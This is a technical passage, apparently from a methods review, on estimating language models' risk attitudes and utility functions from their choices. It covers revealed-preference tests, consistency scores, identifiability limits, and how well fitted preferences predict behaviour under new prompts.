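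The match is exact for any one-token answer, even to a factual question, so it does not show that the logits express preferences. For that, the logits must also be consistent from one prompt to another. Buchanan and Foster tested this with choices between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation in per cent. They summarised each model's preferences by a single number for risk aversion, which we can call r:

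value = return − r × (return² + standard deviation²)

The difference between the logits for A and B should then equal a scale factor, κ, times the difference in value, plus a constant for any tendency to favour the option labelled A. To remove that constant, Buchanan and Foster also presented each pair with the labels swapped and took half the difference between the two results. Like the cost ratios in the medical model, r does not depend on the scale.

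For example, one portfolio might return 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 40%. The second returns 7 points more, but its squared terms sum to 1,744 instead of 125, a difference of 1,619. A model should therefore prefer the second only if r is below 7/1,619, or about 0.0043. The estimates of r ranged from 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B, so the 12 models would not all choose the same portfolio, although all were risk-averse.

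Buchanan and Foster used six diagnostics to check whether the choices supported this description, each with a maximum score of 1.

| Diagnostic | What a perfect score requires | Scores of the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model gives no probability to tokens other than the offered labels | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two labels for the same portfolio are equally probable | 0.000 to 0.836 |
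| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is more probable | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Choices among three portfolios do not form a cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | Preference reverses somewhere as a portfolio gradually improves from worse to better than another | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both others leaves the odds between them unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

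They conclude that the models are coherent about risk and return but sensitive to features that should be irrelevant. When both labels described the same portfolio, seven of the 12 models scored below 0.02 on reflexivity, so they almost always chose the same label. An independence score of 0.122 corresponds to multiplying or dividing the odds between the original portfolios by about 15, and a score of 0.920 to changing those odds by about 17%.

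The contrast is probably real, but the scoring exaggerates it. The monotonicity and transitivity scores depend only on which portfolio the model is more likely to choose after averaging over both orders, while the reflexivity and independence scores measure the size of any deviation. The continuity score is especially lenient because it requires only that the model favour each side at some point along the path, so a sudden jump between strong opposite preferences would pass.

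Buchanan and Foster also counted how often an open-weight model chose the same position after they swapped the portfolios. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk. It happened in 14% of pairs that required a trade-off, and in 42% of pairs with equal value under the fitted preferences. An evaluator who ignored the order would see errors concentrated among close choices, as expected under the softmax, but many of those errors would be due to the order.

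### How stable the fitted risk attitudes are

Buchanan and Foster had selected their portfolio pairs to make the estimates as precise as possible. When they instead drew pairs at random from the same range, the risk aversion estimate r changed by at most 12% for any open-weight model, while the scale factor κ, which reflects the noise level, rose by 7% to 47%. Risk aversion was therefore more stable across the two sets of pairs than noise was. The effect of position was not always stable. Qwen 3 8B favoured the first option on the selected pairs and the second on the random ones.

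Changing the wording had a larger effect on some models. Buchanan and Foster rewrote the prompt as a compact list, and also as sentences with slightly different verbs, while the portfolios stayed the same.

| Model | r, original wording | r, compact list | r, reworded sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
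| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

Gemma 4 kept nearly the same risk attitude throughout, while Llama 3.1 8B went from strongly risk-averse to almost indifferent to risk. An evaluator could not have foreseen Llama's shift from the quality of the original fit. The fitted formula explained 89% of the variation in logit differences for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, yet Qwen's estimate changed by less than a fifth.

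When Buchanan and Foster let four of their models reason before answering, r fell by over 40% in two and rose by about a quarter in the other two. The position effect became stronger in all four, and in one it also changed direction. These were small models, so the result may not apply to current systems built for long reasoning.

### Recovering preferences that the researchers installed

Normally nobody knows a language model's true preferences, so an evaluator cannot check whether the fitted preferences match them. To make this check possible, Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have known risk attitudes, one almost risk-neutral (r = 0.0001) and one more risk-averse (r = 0.0045). For each pair of portfolios, the training moved the difference between the model's logits towards the difference implied by the target preferences. They then applied the same estimation method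 to pairs not used in training.

| Target r | Estimated r | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

The estimation method works well here, with estimates off by 13% and 1% from their targets, though not quite as well as Buchanan and Foster claim. They state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each target is more than three of their reported standard errors from its estimate.

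This result shows that the method can recover preferences of the assumed form when a model has them, but not that untrained models have such preferences. The test data were also held out but not out of distribution, because they had the same format as the training data and covered a narrower range of returns and risks.

In an earlier version of the training, a nearly perfect fit to choices between two options was a poor guide to the odds among three. This version used fewer of the extra terms that penalise inconsistency between layouts, so it gives a better idea of what happens when the format changes. Its almost risk-neutral model also had an estimated r of 0.0001, and the fitted formula explained 99.97% of the variation on two-portfolio menus. But when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both, the model's independence score was only 0.355, which corresponds to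 a change in the odds between the original two by a factor of more than four.

The final version of the training penalised this kind of inconsistency directly and raised the score to 0.948. The improvement shows that developers can train a model to be more consistent across these layouts, but it gives little evidence about layouts the training did not cover.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors

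Armstrong and Mindermann studied the identification problem in a general form. They describe an agent by a reward function, which scores its actions in each situation, and a planner, which turns the rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and wants to recover both parts.

Their first theorem states that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is short: choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are. One might expect a preference for simple explanations to rule out such contrived planners, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not. They give three contrived accounts that fit any behaviour:

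- The agent has no preferences and follows a fixed list of responses.
- The agent is perfectly rational, and its reward is for doing exactly what it does.
- The agent always chooses the action with the lowest reward, and the reward penalises exactly what it does.

Each of these accounts takes little more space to write down than the behaviour itself, and no account can be much shorter than that, because every account has to generate the behaviour. They argue that an account with realistic preferences and biases would be longer. Any realistic account can also be changed so that every reward is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of its rewards, which produces the same behaviour and makes the description hardly any longer.

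The softmax formula has the same sign ambiguity, because reversing the signs of β and all the losses leaves every choice probability unchanged. The choices therefore can't distinguish a model that tends to minimise one set of losses from one that tends to maximise the negatives of those losses. Setting β to 1 fixes the scale and also assumes that the model tends to choose options with lower losses.

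Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because observation alone cannot justify them. Buchanan and Foster make another such assumption when they treat the effect of position as a bias rather than a preference for the first option. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the evaluator should recognise that neither comes from the data.

One objection is that this argument would also rule out using simplicity to find the laws of physics. Physicists separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions, and they too could invent contrived divisions that fit everything they have observed, yet simplicity seems to help them find the right laws. It might also help separate an agent's preferences from its biases, if a realistic account of both turned out to be the shortest way to generate the agent's behaviour. This is a fair challenge to the claim that realistic accounts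 are longer than contrived ones. It is a weaker challenge to the argument from the mirror image, which differs from the realistic account only by a short instruction to reverse the signs.

The theorem is less damaging for prediction than for inferring rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so all the accounts make the same, correct predictions. They are concerned that an AI system acting on a person's behalf might pursue the wrong rewards. An evaluator of a language model, however, has seen only its answers to some prompts, and accounts that agree on those prompts can disagree on others.

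### Equal fits with different predictions

Even without errors, two different loss functions can produce the same decisions. Yamin and colleagues assume that deferring incurs the same loss whether or not the patient is ill. But deferral could be worse for patients who are ill, because it delays their treatment.

| | Equal deferral costs | Unequal deferral costs |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 1 | 1 |
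| Missed diagnosis | 4 | 2.2 |
| Deferring on an ill patient | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Deferring on a healthy patient | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Best answer is "not ill" | below 12.5% | below 12.5% |
| Best answer is "ill" | above 50% | above 50% |
| Cut-off for "ill" if the model cannot defer | 20% | 31.25% |

Both sets of costs lead to the same best answer for every patient, although a missed diagnosis is four times as bad as a false alarm in one set and only 2.2 times as bad in the other. If the hospital removed the option to defer, the best answer for a patient with a 25% chance of being ill would be "ill" under the ratio of 4 and "not ill" under the ratio of 2.2. The pattern of errors might distinguish the two sets even while deferring is allowed, but only if the softmax describes those errors correctly. The forced answers that the May study collects would be more direct evidence.

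A preference can also be confused with a habit. The baseline prompt in the May study includes a sample reply in which the model declines to decide. Suppose that the false-alarm and missed-diagnosis costs are 10 and 40. The model's deferral cost might be 5, with no effect from the sample reply, or 7, with the sample reply making deferral more attractive by 2. The softmax uses only the deferral cost minus the sample reply's effect, which is 5 in both cases, so the two accounts give identical probabilities for every patient.

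If the evaluator deletes the sample reply, the first account still predicts the model will defer 73% of the time on a patient at 40%. The second predicts it will defer only 27% of the time and answer "ill" in almost all other cases. An evaluator who used the fitted penalty of 5 for the new prompt would be relying on the first account without testing it.

A short planning horizon creates a similar ambiguity. Suppose a model skips a cheap test that would have prevented a serious error two steps later. It may treat the error as unimportant or may not look that far ahead. If the evaluator rewrites the task so that the error follows immediately, a short-sighted model should start ordering the test, while a model that treats the error as unimportant should still skip the test.

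Collecting more patients under the original prompt would not resolve either ambiguity. In the deferral example, it would only make the estimated difference of 5 more precise. The evaluator has to vary the sample reply while keeping the patients the same, and fit a separate term for the reply's effect, as Buchanan and Foster did for the order of the portfolios. This separates the cost from the habit only if the cost stays the same when the sample reply changes.

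## Measuring how far the choices depart from utility maximisation

The fitting procedure returns a utility function even for a model whose answers don't follow any consistent one, so the evaluator has to check how well the function fits the answers. The evaluator can count the answers that match the fitted function, or look for contradictions among the choices that no utility function could explain. Either method can make a model look more consistent than it is.

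### The consistency score

The consistency score is the share of answers that minimise expected loss under the fitted costs and the model's probabilities. Yamin and colleagues calculated it for the baseline prompt and for prompts that added a reference probability, the model's own reported probability or a cost function. They refitted the costs for each prompt. They also calculated the score using the costs the model stated when asked. The table gives averages over the four medical domains.

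| Costs used for the score | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted, baseline prompt | 82.2% | 74.6% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| Fitted, reference probability in the prompt | 89.8% | 99.2% | 90.6% | 98.8% |
| Fitted, model's own probability in the prompt | 86.9% | 100.0% | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Fitted, cost function in the prompt | 77.4% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 73.7% |
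| Stated for the condition in general | 24.2% | 58.0% | 54.8% | 41.2% |
| Stated for the particular patient | 28.0% | 57.9% | 60.4% | 32.4% |

Adding a probability to the prompt raised every model's average score. The models may choose more consistently when the prompt includes a probability. The evaluator may also have a better measure of the belief behind each choice, because the number in the prompt replaces a report from a separate conversation. If so, some of the misfit under the baseline prompt comes from measuring beliefs badly, but the score doesn't measure how much.

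Yamin and colleagues appear to have scored the fitted costs on the same decisions they used for the fit. This probably inflates the score only a little, since the fit adjusts just two cost ratios. The fitted costs do not always have the highest score. On infant crying, GPT-5 at high reasoning scored 60.8% with the fitted costs and 64.4% with the costs it stated for colic in general. Llama scored 60.3% and 66.0%. If the costs had been chosen to maximise the score, no other single set could have scored higher on the same decisions. They were instead fitted by maximum likelihood, which can produce fewer matches because it heavily penalises costs that make any answer extremely improbable.

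The score also treats all mismatches alike. With the invented costs of 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed diagnosis and 0.5 for a deferral, answering "ill" instead of deferring on a patient with a 40% chance of being ill adds 0.1 to the expected loss. Answering "not ill" instead of "ill" when the chance is 95% adds 3.75. An evaluator can report the average added loss next to the score to show whether the mismatches are close calls or serious errors.

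The random utility model predicts many mismatches when the noise is large, so a low score alone is not evidence against it. For three patients at 5%, 40% and 80%, a model that followed the softmax formula exactly, with the invented costs and β = 1, would give the best answer 49% of the time on average. With costs ten times as large, it would do so 88% of the time. The evaluator should compare the observed score with the score the fitted formula predicts. If Llama's 61.3% is close to that prediction, noise may be enough to explain it, but if the formula predicts 80%, something is wrong with the formula or the beliefs.

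### Stated costs and fitted costs

The models generally stated a higher ratio of missed-diagnosis cost to false-alarm cost than the fit implied, and both GPT-5 settings also overstated the relative cost of deferring. Describing the particular patient before asking for the costs did not reliably make the stated costs match the model's decisions better. It raised Llama's score by 5.6 points, lowered DeepSeek's by 8.8 and left the score of GPT-5 at high reasoning almost unchanged.

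Llama's patient-specific costs scored 60.4%, almost as high as its fitted costs at 61.3%. The two averages conceal large differences between domains:

| Domain | Llama's fitted costs | Llama's costs stated for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 49.5% | 68.0% |
| Infant crying | 60.3% | 62.0% |
| Fever | 60.1% | 69.5% |
| Diabetes | 75.2% | 42.0% |

In three of the four domains, Llama's stated costs explained its decisions better than the fitted costs did. The stated costs had an advantage because they could vary from patient to patient, unlike the fitted costs. Still, a fit that accounts for under half of the heart-disease decisions describes Llama poorly, and an evaluator should not assume it is correct when judging Llama's self-reports.

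The low scores for stated costs may also depend heavily on deferral. The prompt for stated costs describes deferral as "deferring to further testing", whereas the decision prompt only asks whether the model can decide. A model might reasonably put a high cost on further tests and still say it cannot decide. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed diagnosis costs 4, deferring is never the best answer once it costs more than 0.8. A model that stated those two costs and a deferral cost of 1, but deferred on every patient, would score 0%, even if it had stated the ratio between the two error costs correctly.

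### High scores from models that always give the same answer

GPT-5 at minimal reasoning scored 98.6% on diabetes, the highest baseline score of any model in any domain. With its stated costs, general or patient-specific, it scored 0% there.

The most likely explanation is that GPT-5 deferred on nearly every patient but stated a deferral cost so high that, by its own stated costs, deferring was never the best choice. This is an inference, because Yamin and colleagues do not report how often each model gave each answer. But they do say that some models almost always defer under the baseline prompt, and if GPT-5 had given a mixture of answers, its stated costs would probably have matched at least a few by luck. If this explanation is right, the rule "always defer" would score about as high as the fitted costs, and we could learn almost nothing from the 98.6% about how the model weighs the two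 kinds of error.

When the prompt included the model's own probability, its diabetes score fell to 72.0%. Yamin and colleagues found that supplying probabilities generally made models more decisive. The lower score may therefore come from more informative choices, because a model that gives several different answers has more opportunities to depart from the fitted rule.

The diabetes results also raise the averages. Without them, GPT-5 at minimal reasoning averages 76.7% instead of 82.2%, and DeepSeek, which scored 93.4% on diabetes, averages 66.4% instead of 73.1%. The averages of the other two models fall by less than five points each.

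To detect this problem, an evaluator can compare the consistency score with the score from always predicting the model's most common answer. Some set of costs can always reach that second score, because any single answer can be made best for every patient, as deferring is when its cost is zero. Suppose a model defers on 95 of 100 patients and the fitted costs match 96 of its answers. That is one more than always predicting deferral would match. Now suppose another model defers on 40 patients, gives each other answer less often, and the fitted costs match 80 of its answers. That is 40 more than always predicting deferral would match, so the fitted costs are much more informative about the second model, although its consistency score is lower.

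### Contradictions that no utility function can explain

A poor fit may mean only that the evaluator chose the wrong formula for utility. Afriat's test avoids this problem because it covers every increasing utility function. For example, a model might have $10 to spend on tea and coffee and answer two questions with different prices.

| Question | Price of tea | Price of coffee | The model buys | Cost of that basket | Cost of the other basket |
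|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 tea, 4 coffee | $10 | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 tea, 2 coffee | $10 | $8 |

Each time, the model could have bought the other basket and kept $2, so it revealed a preference for the coffee-heavy basket in its first answer and for the tea-heavy basket in its second. These choices violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference, and no increasing utility function can account for both.

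The axiom gives only a pass or a fail, so Afriat also proposed an efficiency index that measures how serious the contradictions are. To calculate it, we count an alternative basket as affordable only if it costs no more than a fraction *e* of the budget. The index is the largest *e* at which no contradictions remain, and 1 is a perfect score. In the example the index is 0.8, because below that level neither basket counts as affordable when the other is chosen.

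Since *e* has to be low enough to remove every contradiction, the worst contradiction determines the index. A single bad answer among 25 can lower it substantially, while many small contradictions may leave it close to 1. The consistency score counts mismatches and ignores their size, so many small contradictions can lower it more than a single large one.

Andrews (2026) also points out in *Revealed Rationality* the flaw that the index can equal 1 even when the choices violate the axiom, if an alternative basket costs exactly the whole budget. He proves that drawing the prices at random from a continuous range rules out such ties with probability one, as long as each choice depends only on its own prices and budget.

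### Why passing may mean little

Whether Afriat's test can detect an inconsistent model depends on the budgets. Suppose a chooser in the tea and coffee example spends a random share of the $10 on tea each time. The two purchases contradict each other only if the chooser spends less than a third of the money on tea in the first question and more than two-thirds in the second. This has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%, so a random chooser passes about 89% of the time.

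If the budget in the second question were $25 instead of $10, the random chooser would always pass. Any basket that used up the $25 would have been too expensive in the first question, so the two choices could never contradict each other. The test's power, which is its probability of detecting a chooser who does not maximise utility, would therefore be zero.

Asking more questions with crossing budgets raises the test's power, which evaluators can measure by simulating random choosers on the same budgets. But a test that detects random choice can still miss other ways of failing to maximise a sensible utility function. A model that ignores the prices and always spends half its money on each good will pass, however many questions it answers, because that policy maximises some utility function.

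*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* reported average indices above 0.997 in all four of its domains. Andrews accepts that its tests had enough power for their purpose, but notes that they used two goods and a fairly small number of budgets. He expects richer problems to be more demanding. They are also easy to run on language models, which can answer far more questions than human subjects can.

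### Tests specific to expected utility

Afriat's condition has a further weakness when outcomes are uncertain. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Be Homo Economicus*, asked GPT-4 to divide 100 points between two assets, only one of which would pay, with equal odds. Suppose asset A returns $0.50 a point and asset B returns $0.90. A model that puts everything into A has a 50% chance of $50, when it could have had a 50% chance of $90. This is a mistake whatever its attitude to risk. But a model that always puts everything into A, perhaps from a habit of picking the first option, will pass Afriat's test with a perfect index of 1, because its choices maximise the amount it receives if A pays.

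Kim and colleagues therefore added a second index, which measures how far the choices are from those of a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser. The index is zero if the choices match exactly and rises with the size of the adjustments needed to make them match. GPT-4 answered 25 questions at a time in different roles.

| Role given to GPT-4 | Average efficiency index (1 is perfect) | Average deviation from expected utility (0 is perfect) |
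|---|---|---|
| Human decision-maker | 0.998 | 0.106 |
| Recommendation system, no customer data | 1.000 | 0.144 |
| Recommendation system, given a customer's past choices | 0.970 | 0.849 |

GPT-4 was more consistent on both measures and in every role than the human subjects of an earlier experiment. The larger deviation in the last row may come partly from the customers, since people's choices also depart from expected utility.

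These results are mainly of historical interest because newer models have long since replaced GPT-4. The design also made it easier for GPT-4 to keep its later choices consistent with its earlier ones. As a decision-maker, it saw all its previous answers before each new question, and as a recommendation system, it gave all 25 recommendations in a single response. The experiment did not test whether choices stay consistent across separate conversations, which an evaluator would rely on when presenting each patient to the model in a new conversation.

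Kim and colleagues also found a small systematic departure from expected utility. As a decision-maker, GPT-4 on average weighted the better of the two payoffs at about 53%, although its actual probability was 50%. The human subjects weighted it at about 44%. A departure like this need not hurt prediction, because the evaluator can add a parameter for it to the fitted formula.

#### Choices with unknown odds

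When the model isn't told the odds, a test of expected utility has to allow for any beliefs about them. Andrews recommends a condition that the economists Echenique and Saito studied in 2015. They proved that it holds exactly when some set of probabilities, combined with some risk-averse utility function, accounts for all the choices. An invented example shows how choices can fail this condition and still pass Afriat's test. The model has $10 to spend on two kinds of ticket. One pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and the other pays $1 if it stays dry. The prices below are per ten tickets.

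| Question | Price of a rain bundle | Price of a dry bundle | The model buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 rain, 2 dry |
| 2 | $1 | $1 | 4 rain, 6 dry |

In the first question, the model buys more rain bundles than dry ones, although they cost twice as much. A risk-averse buyer would do this only if rain seemed at least twice as likely as dry weather. In the second question, it buys more dry bundles at equal prices, which makes sense only if dry weather seems at least as likely as rain. No single belief about the weather fits both purchases. The choices still pass Afriat's test, because the second purchase would have cost $14 in the first question, more than the model had to spend, so the model never turned it down.

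To measure the size of such failures, Andrews proposes an index under which one holding counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a fraction *e*. As with Afriat's index, a perfect score is 1. The example scores 2/3 because multiplying the model's 6 dry bundles by 2/3 gives 4, which is no more than its 4 rain bundles, so the contradiction disappears.

Andrews also suggests a test for probabilities alone. If a model gives a 30% probability to "ill" and 60% to "not ill", someone could pay it $0.90 for a pair of bets certain to return $1. The guaranteed profit measures how incoherent the probabilities are. None of his three tests requires the right answers or any human judgements, and he proposes using the results both for evaluation and as penalties in training. He stresses that coherence is not enough for good behaviour, because a perfectly coherent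 model could have terrible beliefs and preferences.

According to Andrews, nobody appears to have tested language models for subjective expected utility in this way. The second index used by Kim and colleagues is closely related, but their prompts stated the odds. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen as evidence that prompts affect the simpler tests. In that study, giving models specialised roles, such as "economist", substantially reduced how often they satisfied the generalized axiom. Andrews therefore recommends keeping the role fixed within each batch of questions.

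An evaluator could apply these tests to diagnosis by rewriting the medical decision as an allocation, for example by asking the model to divide a sum of money between payments that depend on whether the patient is ill. But the result would describe the model's behaviour in the allocation task, and someone would still have to show that it applies to diagnosis.

### Coherence across 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues tested coherence on a much larger scale, with 18 open-source and five proprietary models and 500 written outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or an asteroid devastating the Earth. These form nearly 125,000 pairs, so the researchers sampled about 9,000, asked about each one 20 times, and fitted the utilities to the answers. They mostly sampled pairs whose two outcomes had similar utilities according to the fit so far. They then used the fitted utilities to predict each model's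 choices on other pairs picked at random.

The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The utilities generally fitted more capable models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples.

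Mazeika and colleagues also ran several tests of whether the utilities behave like those of an agent pursuing goals. The table shows how the results correlate with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which they use to measure capability.

| What they measured | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the fitted utilities on held-out pairs | 0.76 |
| Gap between a lottery's utility and the weighted average of its outcomes, with stated odds | −0.87 |
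| The same gap when the model has to judge the odds, as with an election | −0.68 |
| Gap between the utility of an intermediate step and the value of what it leads to | −0.56 |
| Share of open-ended questions answered with the highest-utility option | 0.87 |

All five results suggest that models come closer to maximising utility as they become more capable. In the lottery test, for instance, a 50% chance of $100 should have a utility halfway between that of $100 and that of nothing, and more capable models came closer to this. The trend may overstate how much better they handle probabilities, because weaker models also answer more erratically. Erratic answers make the estimated utilities less precise, which would move them further from the halfway point even if a model weighted the outcomes correctly on average. On the open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the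 largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time, so the fitted utilities left many of these answers unexplained.

The high accuracy on held-out pairs also depends on which pairs the test includes. Many pairs drawn at random from such different outcomes are easy, such as a kayak and an asteroid. The weaker models' poorer results show that the test is not trivial, but an evaluator who needs to predict a close trade-off should look at the accuracy on close pairs. Leaving out inconsistent models can create a similar problem. When Mazeika and colleagues studied choices between money now and money later, their main analysis excluded models whose answers did not form a consistent curve, so the results describe only the models whose answers did.

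#### The claim that retrained utilities generalise

Mazeika and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B to adopt the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which language models played citizens drawn from US census data. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They say the change generalises "robustly to scenarios beyond the training distribution".

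The evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests. Agreement on further questions put to the same assembly is closer to held-out prediction than to out-of-distribution prediction. The retrained model's preferences on US policies also moved away from the cluster formed by other models. This is better evidence because it concerns a particular area of policy, but the questions still used the same forced-choice format. On the open-ended questions, where the format did change, the share of answers with the highest utility fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. The paper interprets this to mean that the model's use of its utilities was mostly preserved, but both figures are low.

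#### Objections to the utility results

Mazeika and colleagues ask the model which state of the world it would prefer, and its answer has no consequences. They acknowledged in the first version of their paper that their main method elicits stated preferences. High coherence among such answers does not show that the model would act on them.

A second objection is that forcing a choice creates preferences the model would not otherwise have. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o stopped favouring some countries' lives over others' when it was given the option of expressing no preference.

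Researchers also dispute how coherent the answers are. Andrews reports that later stress tests by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found substantial remaining incoherence, and he regards the strength of the original finding as contested.

The later conference version partly addresses these concerns. Mazeika and colleagues added the comparison with random answers, which shows that not just any set of answers would fit a utility function. The comparison doesn't address the objection to forced choice, since a model can answer a badly designed question consistently. They also acknowledged that the prompts leave the current state of the world unspecified, so a model that believes cancer has already been cured may place a low value on the outcome "cancer has been cured". In their conclusion, they dropped the word "genuine" from the original phrase "genuine internal utilities".

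Their strongest reply to the objection that the utilities exist only in the questionnaire is that simple linear predictors can be trained to read an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. In the largest Llama model they tried, these predictors were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities, while in the smallest their accuracy was near chance. This shows that large models contain information about how they will answer, but not that they use it in other kinds of tasks.

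### Separating random error, bias and changing rules

The measures differ in how they respond to random error, a constant bias such as favouring the first option, and a rule that changes with the context.

| Measure | Random error | Constant pull towards the first option | Rule that changes with the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | Lowers it | May not lower it, because the fitted costs absorb the pull | Lowers it, but looks like random error |
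| Afriat's index | Lowers it if the budgets cross enough | Can leave it at 1 | Can lower it only if one batch mixes the contexts |
| Expected-utility index with known odds | Lowers the match | Lowers the match when the first option is the worse one | Can lower the match only if one batch mixes the contexts |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs, averaged over both orders | Lowers it, mostly on close pairs | Looks like indifference | Stays hidden if all the questions use one template |

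An evaluator can separate all three by comparing numbers, but not from any single number in the table. Andrews suggests putting the same problem to the model in several wordings and counting the contradictions between its answers. An evaluator can also calculate the index for each wording separately, then for all of them together. If a model scores 1 within each wording but 0.8 on the combined answers, it is following a different rule for each wording. If it scores 0.8 even within a single wording, either its answers are noisy or something else in the questions is affecting them.

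The consistency score is more useful when the evaluator breaks it down in the same way. In the earlier example, the noisy model and the switching model both scored 80%. Breaking down the scores by distance from the cut-off would identify the noisy model, and breaking them down by whether the prompt contained a number would identify the switching model.

This works only for features that the evaluator thinks to check and that vary in the original prompts.

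## Designing a test on conditions the fit has not seen

To test a feature that never varied in the original prompts, the evaluator has to change it, predict the new answers from the fitted costs, and compare them with the model's actual answers. How much a correct prediction proves depends on the size of the change and whether a simpler method would have predicted the same answers.

### How far to move from the original prompts

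The table lists five kinds of change, starting with the one closest to the fitted data.

| Change | Example | What success would show | What could explain a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | More patients, same prompt | The costs did not just absorb accidents of the sample | Too little data, or the wrong formula |
| New wording | The same question with the options reordered | The costs do not depend on that feature of the wording | The costs partly describe the old prompt |
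| New goals or beliefs | A prompt that supplies a cost function or a probability | Costs and beliefs can change separately | The model ignored the addition, or the addition changed something else as well |
| New decision task | Deciding which patients a doctor should see first | The same trade-off guides more than one kind of decision | The trade-off belongs to the old task, or the evaluator translated the costs wrongly |
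| New form of behaviour | Writing advice to a patient | The preferences affect more than choices from a list | The preferences do not affect this behaviour, or the evaluator measured it too crudely |

Failures are harder to interpret under the larger changes further down the table, so it helps to test the smaller ones first. Suppose costs fitted to a model's diagnoses fail to predict which patients it sends to the doctor first. If the same costs had already failed when the evaluator reordered the options, the evaluator would learn little about triage from the second failure. If they had still predicted the model's choices after reordering and rewording, the change of task would be a much more likely cause.

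The order reflects how much the evaluator changes, which does not always match how much the model's behaviour changes. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, a compact layout alone removed nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's risk aversion. A model could therefore fail on new wording but still follow a new cost function well.

### A forecast for a railway before it opened

Economists have faced the same problem in predicting the effects of government policies. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships estimated under one policy may break down under another, because people adjust their behaviour. For example, firms may have hired more workers in years when inflation was unexpectedly high. A government that deliberately kept inflation high would not get the same extra hiring, because firms would come to expect the inflation. One response to the Lucas critique is to estimate people's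 preferences instead, as in the study of Danish car owners. But the critique applies to preferences too if they depend on the conditions in which people made their choices.

San Francisco's BART railway provided an early test of a random utility model under new conditions. In Access Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden describes how his team surveyed commuters before the railway was running, estimated how they weighed costs and travel times, and interviewed them again in 1975. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden reports that his own forecast was 6.3% and the actual share was 6.2%.

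He adds that the forecast was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport. Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, shows how large this error was. Train estimated a logit model from 771 workers who could drive alone, share a car or take a bus. He then kept the coefficients fixed, added three ways of using BART, and predicted the choices of people sampled after the railway opened.

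| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus, reached on foot | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Bus, reached by car | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9% | 5.2% |

The three BART rows add up to a predicted share of 12.3% and an actual share of 6.8%, so this forecast was not much better than the official one. Train then removed the option of walking to BART, and the four people who had chosen it, and repeated the comparison. The two remaining BART options add up to 6.3% predicted and 6.2% actual, the same figures that McFadden gives. McFadden does not explain how he calculated them, but if they come from this second comparison, they leave out the option that the model predicted worst. The close match was also partly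 luck. Train's percentages imply that only about 39 of some 630 people used these two options, so sampling error alone could have moved the actual share by about two percentage points either way.

Train concluded that the errors did not come mainly from the logit's assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which can exaggerate the total demand for several similar options. Two models without this assumption still overpredicted public transport by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the logit. When he fitted a model to the later data, commuters avoided walking to BART more than its measured costs and times could explain. Some unmeasured feature of that option seemed to put them off, and the earlier data could not have revealed it. The inputs were also probably wrong. Train had calculated the later walking times from a planned bus network with more lines than actually existed, which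 made the average walk to a bus appear 44% shorter than before.

An evaluator of language models could choose the wrong formula for errors, overlook a feature that only the new prompt contains, or use probabilities that differ from the ones the model acts on. A failed prediction alone therefore does not show that the model's preferences changed.

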